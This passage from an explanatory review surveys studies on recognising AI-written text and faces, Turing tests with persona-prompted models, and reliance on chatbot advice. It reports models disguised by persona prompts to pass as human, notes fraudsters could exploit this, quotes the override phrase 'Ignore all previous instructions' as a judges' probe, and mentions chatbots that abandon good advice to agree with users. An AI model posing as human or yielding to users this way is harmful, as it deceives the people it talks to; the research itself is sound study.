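Some people can recognise AI-written text very well even when average accuracy is near 50%. Russell and colleagues first gave 60 articles to five people with varied experience of LLMs. Four did about as well as guessing, while the fifth, who edited LLM text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth person's, and all did well. Together, these five experts caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about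 3.3. They had no special training, and nobody told them which answers were right.

The experts could not easily use topic or length to identify the AI articles, because each one shared its title and subtitle with a human article from a publication such as *The New York Times* or *National Geographic*, and the researchers asked the model for a similar length. The experts then judged four more sets of 60, which included articles from other models, articles that the researchers had paraphrased, and articles that they had prompted a model to make more human. The majority verdict of the five experts was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

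The experts knew which words LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings, and knew that journalists repeat the word "says" where a model tends to vary it. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary but didn't know which words mattered. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39.

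Individual experts were less dependable than the group. One had done well with earlier models but caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. This expert had put too much weight on an informal tone, and caught none of the articles when the researchers prompted the same model to sound more human. Another expert caught 90% in that round but wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles as AI-made. All five experts had to write a paragraph explaining each answer, so they read far more closely than someone scrolling through reviews.

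Some people are also consistently better than others at recognising AI-made faces, but experience with AI does not seem to be the reason. Jason Chow, Rankin McGugin and Isabel Gauthier developed the AI Face Test to measure these differences. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) reports that people who did well on the test also did well when they retook it. The best predictor was a general ability to tell similar-looking objects apart, which also helps people read chest X-rays. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Are Naturally Better at Detecting AI Images*, this ability predicted performance better than intelligence, face recognition or experience with AI. People with more of it relied less on individual cues in the image, so their advantage probably came from more robust vision rather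 than from being better at spotting flaws.

Experience may matter more for text because a frequent user can learn which words and phrases a model tends to use. Some people may still improve even if differences in ability between people are stable. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) describes an experiment with 664 participants at four British universities, in which five minutes of training helped people recognise faces from StyleGAN3, an image generator.

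### Short stories with true and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied both recognition and taste in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. They used six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Each of 1,682 adults read one story. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, and sometimes this was false.

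Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human-written, regardless of the actual author. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories that readers believed a human had written. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the same penalty for an AI label across many styles of poetry and prose.

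In two further experiments, with 905 adults in total, each participant read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to identify which one a person had written. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports accuracy of about 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other. Because participants chose between two stories, a general tendency to answer "human" cannot explain the 40% score. That score suggests that many readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They may have preferred the ChatGPT story and assumed that a person wrote the better one.

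Participants who reported more expertise with AI did better, while those who reported more expertise with fiction did not. This fits Russell and colleagues' finding that practice with LLMs helps. The ratings are harder to generalise because three human stories cannot represent human fiction. ChatGPT's small advantage could disappear with better human stories or grow with worse ones.

### How often would an accusation be false?

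Mistaking human writing for AI can also harm the writer. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that some authors have lost publishing deals, or had their books pulled from sale, after being accused of using AI. Teachers who act on their own impression of an essay risk wrongly accusing students, and most accuracy figures understate that risk.

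Fiedler and Döpke (2025) showed 63 university lecturers excerpts in the style of German theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, according to Ramos. If lecturers with this ability marked 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200, they would flag 114 of the AI essays (57%) and wrongly flag 288 of the 800 human essays (36%). About 72% of their 402 accusations would be false, and they would miss 86 AI essays.

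These lecturers would judge about 63% of the essays correctly, compared with about 80% for a lecturer who never accused anyone. Human essays outnumber AI ones by four to one, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces many false accusations. At these rates, an accusation is more likely to be true than false only when AI has written more than about 39% of the essays.

The same calculation for other groups shows how much skill would be necessary:

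| Judges | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | AI essays flagged (of 200) | Human essays flagged (of 800) | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues | 57% | 52% | 0.1 | 113 | 416 | 79% |
| Lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke | 57% | 36% | 0.5 | 114 | 288 | 72% |
| Participants in *DEDICAITE* | 58% | 28% | 0.8 | 116 | 224 | 66% |
| Expert readers in Russell and colleagues | 93% | 3% | 3.3 | 185 | 26 | 12% |

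If essays were picked at random, 80% of the accusations would be false, so inexperienced readers do almost no better than chance. Even experts would falsely accuse 26 students if only one expert read each essay. A majority vote of five experts would do better, since it flagged none of the 150 human-written articles in the experiments. But a group that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would have about a 22% chance of flagging none of 150 articles, and it would still falsely accuse about 8 of 800 innocent students.

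The calculation assumes that people behave in a classroom as they did in the experiment. Lecturers might accuse fewer students when a career is at stake, which would lower both rates. They may also know a student's earlier work, which is much better evidence than one anonymous excerpt. Experts who can recognise AI versions of magazine articles may find second-year students' essays harder to judge.

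### How old the generators are

Most of these results concern models that developers have since replaced. Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all from 2024. Loth and colleagues used seven models that ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and included small ones such as Llama-2-13b. In a companion study, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably recognise text from any of the six models tested. Jakesch and colleagues' work is older than ChatGPT.

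Ordinary readers probably still perform poorly, because they were already close to guessing with weaker models. The experts' success is more likely to be out of date. They knew which words particular models use often, and one expert failed almost completely when a new kind of model came out during the study. But there may also be more experts than before, because many more people now use chatbots every day. New tests are needed to show which change has been larger.

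Output from newer generators is not always harder to recognise. In Loth and colleagues' study, readers rated text from GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more human than text from GPT-4o, though the difference could be due to chance. Recognition can also vary widely between generators of similar age. In an experiment that Ramos includes, Högemann and colleagues found that 104 adults recognised 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

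People sometimes judge AI faces to be real more often than photographs of real people, but this result can also depend on which photographs the researchers chose. An earlier explanation was that generators produce especially typical White faces. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) paired poor webcam photographs with ChatGPT-4o faces in a similar style, and argues from the results that this explanation is insufficient.

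### When authorship matters

Ramos ends by asking whether people need to recognise AI work. In the studies of personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts, readers' accuracy averaged 58%, and they often thought the AI documents were better. Ramos argues that institutions should stop treating polished prose as evidence of merit. Applicants who could afford an editor had an advantage long before chatbots, and cheap writing help may narrow the gap, especially for people who write in a second language. On this view, admissions staff should look for verifiable facts about a candidate, and reviewers of scientific papers should examine the methods and results.

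This argument is strong where readers can check the content. A radiology report is useful if it describes the scan correctly, and a runner needs a training plan that suits their body, whoever wrote it. The same applies to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. In one study that Ramos includes, 21 security professionals correctly identified the origin of phishing-related content 57% of the time, but an email that asks for a password is dangerous whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

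News readers may also do better to ask whether a story is true than whether AI wrote it. When participants in Loth and colleagues' experiment judged whether AI-written stories were real or fake, they were right 65.8% of the time for true stories and 75.1% for false ones. In both cases, they were less accurate about who had written the stories. But over a long session, their accuracy in spotting fake news fell from 71.2% to 60.9%, while their accuracy in judging AI authorship stayed at around 56%.

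Ramos's argument is weaker where the text is evidence about its author. A restaurant review is worth reading because someone ate the meal, and good description can't replace that. Ramos accepts that fabricated reviews are a different matter, and people recognise them poorly. When Fröhnel and colleagues tested 151 consumers on restaurant reviews, accuracy was 53.2%. Similarly, a student essay is evidence that the student can construct an argument. If a chatbot constructed it, the lecturer learns nothing about the student, even if the essay is excellent.

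Many texts have more than one author, so "human or AI?" may not have a single correct answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that software would check their work for AI. Another 251 people then compared the pieces in pairs and chose the one "written by a human". Both writers had used the chatbot, and most of the text matched its output word for word, so the standard experiment could not have scored these answers as right or wrong. The judges chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Tabach tested this result as if the 1,999 comparisons were independent, but they involved only 41 pieces, so a few unusual ones could account for the difference from 50%.

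## Experiments in which people talk to a hidden AI

A hidden AI ought to be easier to detect in a conversation than in an essay, because people can ask it what it had for lunch or see how it responds to a joke. Researchers study whether people can detect the AI by using the Turing test, which Turing called the imitation game.

### Two-party and three-party tests

In a two-party test, the judge chats with one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In a three-party test, the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time, knows there is one of each, and has to pick the person.

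Jones and Bergen (2026) explain in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* why the three-party test is harder for the machine than the two-party test. A judge who tends to answer "human" helps the machine in a two-party test, but in a three-party test the judge has to reject one of the two partners. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person on the same screen, instead of with a general idea of how people talk. In earlier three-party tests of older LLMs, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

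The natural pass mark in a three-party test is 50%, the score a machine would get if judges could not tell it from the person. Some researchers instead use 30%, based on Turing's remark that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Turing was predicting how machines would do around the year 2000, not setting a criterion. The 30% mark is also too easy, since ELIZA has come close to reaching it. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) applied the 30% mark to online discussions that people only read, and participants mistook the AI discussion for the human one 39% of the time.

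### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) originally reported two experiments with five-minute conversations. The version published in May 2026 added a third experiment with longer conversations.

The first two experiments involved 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge's screen showed two chats side by side, in the style of a messaging app. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that judges could not identify it by its speed. After five minutes, or earlier if they chose, judges picked the partner they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. A typical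 conversation had eight messages, so the judge saw about four replies from each partner.

The researchers analysed 1,023 games. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Hidden AI | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% |
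| Llama-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

A win rate near 50% could mean that the machine was convincing or that bored judges picked at random. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check which. Judges who were guessing would have picked ELIZA as the human about half the time, but they did so in only 23% of the five-minute games. Some of those who picked it did so deliberately, because they expected AI to be polite and helpful and ELIZA was not. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

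Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, each time taking the real person for a machine. Guessing would have given about 50%, so judges must have noticed a difference and misread it, like the readers who took ChatGPT's short stories for human ones. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own ideas of how people and AI systems behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than many real people did.

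The evidence that Llama passed is weaker. Students picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, but a result near 50% in so few games doesn't show that they couldn't tell the difference.

### More time and better questions

In the third experiment, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games and had to talk for the full 15 minutes. The typical conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5's lead over the real people was barely statistically significant, and its win rate was well below GPT-4.5's, but the change of model could explain that lower rate. The same Llama model was used in both tests, and its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, which could be due to chance. The extra time may have helped judges a little, but they still could not reliably identify the human.

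Holding the conversation oneself may not help much either. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones ran a two-party test with 111 students and gave the transcripts to 50 other participants from the same population. The students who had held the conversations were right 64% of the time and those who only read them 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The readers benefited from the first group's questions, so good questions may still matter.

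Most judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments did not ask questions that would be hard for an LLM to answer. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather or human experiences were the least effective for telling AI from human, perhaps because LLMs are trained on a great deal of writing about these subjects.

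Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. A common jailbreak is "Ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either method, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Nobody has shown that teaching these methods would make other people more accurate.

When explaining their verdicts, judges most often mentioned style, such as a typing error, or how smoothly the conversation went. Verdicts were more accurate when judges considered how directly a partner answered questions, or noticed that a partner didn't know something "that any AI should know". Missing knowledge is a useful clue because an LLM has to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers to pass as an ordinary person.

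Frequent chatbot users were no better than other judges at identifying the AI. Russell and colleagues did find that people who often use LLMs for writing can recognise AI articles, but those experts studied whole articles for familiar words and structures, and a persona prompt can remove many such clues from a two-line message. Regular chatbot use is also a much looser measure of experience than daily work on LLM text.

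### A Finnish test and a mass online game

Both groups in Jones and Bergen's first two experiments chatted in English, the language LLMs handle best. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In their three-party test, 36 people each judged and answered questions at the same time, in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

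The model passed by the researchers' criterion, but the test was small. Without the undecided judges, the results are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%. Judges did worst when they relied on language, especially when they took colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a person. They did somewhat better when they considered memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life.

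The online game *Human or Not?* had far more players. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million people had over 10 million two-minute chats in the game's first month, each with a partner who could be a person or a bot. Players correctly identified their partner 68% of the time overall and 60% when the partner was a bot. The bots had backstories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game.

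There were so many games that chance can hardly have affected these percentages. But the players had chosen to hunt for bots, unlike people who chat for other reasons. The game also dates from 2023, so its bots ran on much weaker models than today's, and the short messages gave players little to judge by. The 60% is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do now.

### Does the persona prompt do the work?

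A persona prompt is an instruction telling a model to speak as a particular kind of person. Jones and Bergen's prompt described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose it after trying five prompts and seven models, so their results show what strong models can do with good instructions. With a shorter prompt that left out the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half, even though that prompt still supplied recent news and told the model to convince the judge that it was human.

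One objection is that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit, because slang is an easy disguise. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA. They also argue that a disguise can't be enough in a three-party test, where the machine has to seem more human than a real person. The second argument is only partly convincing, because the real people had no coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

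The objection gives some reason to doubt that these models are intelligent in the way Turing had in mind. It is a much weaker reason not to worry about deception, since anyone who wants to deceive people can write a persona prompt. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it is "relatively easy" to make these models indistinguishable from people.

Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o three prompts and had people read the transcripts. The readers took it for human 84% of the time with a prompt that asked for informal language and spelling mistakes, 64% with a sarcastic persona, and 30% with minimal instructions. A scammer's first prompt could therefore fail, but the scammer can try many prompts and keep the one that gets the most replies.

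The scammer may not need to write the prompt. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and asked it to write a suitable prompt. They added only a rule about the length of its answers. Bergen had said that the models in his own experiments could appear human but were less able to work out what this would take. The Finnish result suggests that a newer model can work out enough of this when asked, though the researchers did not test the model without the prompt.

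A model doesn't always need a persona to pass as human. When GPT-4.5 and Llama had none, judges chose them over a real person as the human in more than a third of games, even though the judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine.

### Imitating a particular person

All these models had to pass as an unspecified human, which should be easier than passing as someone the judge knows. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages, and invited 20 friends and colleagues to judge it. When the system competed with the real researcher, the judges picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, they picked the system in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

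Impersonating someone was also easier in the game than it would be in real life. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so they could not check who they were talking to by asking about last year's birthday present. A suspicious friend could ask that in real life, although a system with access to old messages might know the answer.

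Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared how friends and strangers judged an AI's imitations of one volunteer. They gave a small model about ten years of the volunteer's private messages, either as training data or as input, and asked judges to rank its replies alongside the volunteer's own. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years most often ranked the real replies first. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile, preferred some of the imitations. The judges saw single replies instead of holding a conversation, and a stronger model might have fooled the friends as well. Still, the result suggests that an impostor would more easily fool a new colleague or a distant relative than a close friend.

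### Conversations in which nobody is on guard

Judges in a Turing test know that they may be talking to a machine, while people in ordinary conversations usually have no reason to think about it. Kober and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a warning. Women who knew that their partner might be an AI correctly judged whether it was one about 85% of the time, compared with 52% for women who did not know.

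The difference is large, but only 21 women took part. Ramos's cautious method gives ranges of about 65–95% with a warning and 32–71% without one. Jones and Bergen's judges knew for certain that one partner was a machine and still often chose wrongly, so a warning isn't always enough. It probably helps most when the AI does little to pass as human.

People who aren't looking for a program can mistake even a simple one for a human. Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, studied 92 American women who had texted with an automated service about heart attacks. The service used messages its designers had written by hand, and it introduced itself as HeartBot but did not explicitly say that it was an AI system. When the researchers asked four to six weeks later, 31 of the women (34%) thought they had been texting a human. Some may have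 remembered the conversation poorly, and because nobody texted a real nurse, the study can't show how many would have mistaken a nurse for a bot.

People who open ChatGPT know it is an AI, so these results don't mean that a third of chatbot users think they are talking to a person. Jones and Bergen note that an LLM without special instructions would fail a Turing test by admitting to being AI. The danger is mainly in conversations with strangers, on a dating site or in a text message from an unknown number, where someone may have told a model to hide what it is. Laws that require disclosure are unlikely to stop a person who intends to commit fraud.

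Telling people that a chatbot is human can also change how they behave in the conversation. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves when they believed a chatbot was a person. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than real people did in emotional conversations, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Their two studies had 492 participants, according to the University of Freiburg. A fraudster seeking personal details therefore has good reason to give a chatbot a human name.

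Constant suspicion would also have drawbacks. In Rathi and colleagues' two-party test, the judges who held the conversations mistook their partner for an AI in 29% of the games where the partner was human. Someone who treats every new acquaintance on a dating site as a possible bot may avoid some scams but will probably also turn away some real people.

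## Experiments on following a chatbot's advice

People who ask a chatbot about a tax form or a rash usually know that a machine is answering, but they can still follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Researchers can count both mistakes if they choose questions with known answers.

### How researchers measure reliance

The standard method comes from research on how people use advice from other people. In the judge-advisor design, a participant (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The first answer lets researchers tell apart advice that changed the participant's mind and advice the participant already agreed with.

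Two measures suit questions that have a right answer:

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice received

switch fraction = changes to the advised answer ÷ first answers that differed from the advice

Suppose a student answers 20 quiz questions and the chatbot's answer differs from hers on eight. She switches to its answer on six of those, so her switch fraction is 6/8, or 0.75. Switching helped her if the chatbot was right and hurt her if it was wrong, so researchers need to calculate the fraction separately for right and wrong advice. The fraction for wrong advice measures overreliance, and the share of right advice that people reject measures underreliance.

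For numerical estimates, researchers use a third measure:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a seller values her car at €8,000, sees advice of €10,000 and settles on €8,500, she has given the advice a weight of 500/2,000, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. If the advice were €8,010 and she settled on €8,100, the weight would be 10. The weight also doesn't show whether she moved closer to what the car is worth.

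These measures are poorly suited to open-ended conversations. People often ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own, and having to write one down first may make them think harder than usual. The advice is also rarely a single answer. A woman who asks whether to take a job abroad may read six considerations, accept two, and think of a new question for her employer. The advice also depends on what she types, so poor advice may be due to something she left out, and a chatbot that tends to agree with users may withdraw good advice if she objects.

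The main experiments on chatbots compared people who had advice with people who didn't, or counted how often people followed the advice. They did not collect people's answers from before they saw the advice.

### Reasoning puzzles with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments to test their idea of "cognitive surrender", or uncritically adopting an AI-generated answer. The 1,372 participants, including those in a small online replication, answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

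In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

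| Percentage of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third study, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first study, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 14. In the third study, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 15 points. These figures include puzzles on which people chose not to consult the chatbot.

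The 80% figure is easy to misread, because many participants would have given the tempting wrong answer without the chatbot. People working alone got more than half of the answers wrong. If having a chatbot available did not affect people who ignored it, the fall in accuracy implies that wrong advice caused about 27 errors in every 100 answers on which people consulted it. Most of the other wrong answers would have been wrong without it. Shaw and Nave count every wrong chatbot answer that a participant followed as surrender, but some participants may have thought about the puzzle, reached the same answer, and taken the chatbot's explanation as confirmation.

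The chatbot also made people more confident than their results justified. Those with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without, although their average accuracy was only about 5 points higher. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

**Time pressure.** In the second study, 485 people could use the chatbot, and about half of them had 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. People with the limit did not consult the chatbot more, and they followed wrong advice about as often as people without it (72% compared with 75%). Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, correct answers from it more than offset the time limit's effect on accuracy. Under time pressure, they solved 71% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12% when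 it was wrong.

**Pay and feedback.** In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they had not simply become suspicious of all advice.

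Wrong advice still hurt the performance of people who received pay and feedback. As the table shows, this group did about 22 points better than the unpaid group when solving puzzles alone. Compared with how each group did alone, wrong advice lowered the paid group's performance by about 19 points and the unpaid group's by about 12. The extra effort probably made people better at the puzzles in general, which helped them notice some of the chatbot's errors. The study can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and with only six chatbot-assisted puzzles, people had few chances to learn how often the chatbot was wrong.

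Across the three studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to follow them.

These experiments are good evidence that wrong advice changes answers, but they do not measure how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and participants had no reason at the start to expect that. Real error rates depend on the subject and what counts as an error. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led study, found that 5% to 13% of the answers from four public chatbots were unsafe and that a larger share had some problem.

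If the chatbot in the first study had been wrong 10% of the time and people had responded the same way, they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles with it, compared with 46% alone. Access to it would have lowered their average accuracy only if it had been wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles. The same results can therefore support both a warning against using chatbots uncritically and a case for using them.

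### Can people tell which answers are right?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and answers with a high probability are right more often. Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information about accuracy users lose. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

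One measure of success is discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%, while the participants' estimates scored 59–60%. The default explanations therefore gave readers little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

The other measure is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

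ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had much larger calibration errors than the models, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. For example, if a reader is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in 40 others, of which half are right, her error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18, all from overconfidence. The size of the participants' overestimate partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual performance on easier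 questions would have seemed overconfident here.

In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. Plain wording such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence.

Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. When the confidence expressed in the model's wording matched its internal probabilities, participants became better at judging which of its answers were right. Their own answers did not improve, since they could recognise a doubtful answer about physics without knowing enough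 physics to replace it.

Confident wording can mislead people in other languages too. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to express certainty or doubt when answering exam questions in five languages. About 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The researchers then showed bilingual people, 45 for each of three language pairs, the openings of answers to hard geography questions, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves, and they relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time.

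Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou multiply the two rates to estimate "overreliance risk", the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it. For GPT-4o, the estimate was about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. The model hedged much more in Japanese, but readers gave Japanese hedges less weight than English ones, perhaps because Japanese speakers use such phrases routinely. A developer who tested only English wording could easily miss the higher risk in Japanese.

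The multiplication gives only a rough estimate, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. People could also disagree about whether relying on 65% of such answers is too much. If 85% of them are right and looking up the capital of Kiribati takes a minute, a person could reasonably rely on all of them in a pub quiz, but should still look up the dose of a medicine.

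### Trials with medical questions

In a poll by the health policy organisation KFF, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

The largest of these medical experiments suggests that a knowledgeable chatbot is not enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical situations. They asked participants to name possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search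 engine or a trusted health website.

Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most about a third of cases and chose the right action in at most 44%. The fourth group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

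Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models also misinterpreted some messages. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

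Information was also lost between the chatbot's replies and participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of the conversations, roughly twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. Conversations typically mentioned about two possible conditions, and only 34% of the conditions mentioned were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than the unsorted suggestions. In one sense, participants relied on the chatbot too little, because they left out correct suggestions. But they had no good way to tell which suggestions were correct, and trusting the chatbot more would not have helped them do so.

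The participants only imagined having the symptoms, and real patients might describe pain more fully or take more care. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably have better medical knowledge. But the models in this trial already did well when they had all the facts, so knowledge was not the main problem. A model that asks better questions and gives one clear recommendation might help more than one that scores higher on exams. Developers cannot easily check this by having another model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients performed better than real people and did not predict which situations people would find difficult.

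People with medical training may get more from the same kind of help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who used an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. The students probably knew which findings to mention and which suggestions made sense. But the two trials used different cases, so training may not explain all of the difference in their results.

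Later research has begun to involve real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a Google chatbot in a primary care clinic. The chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation under the preset safety rules, but they corrected or added to as many as six. A chatbot that asks the questions itself might prevent some of the omissions in the British trial. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients made better decisions, and 98 conversations are too few to rule out a rare dangerous error.

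### Why people reject correct advice

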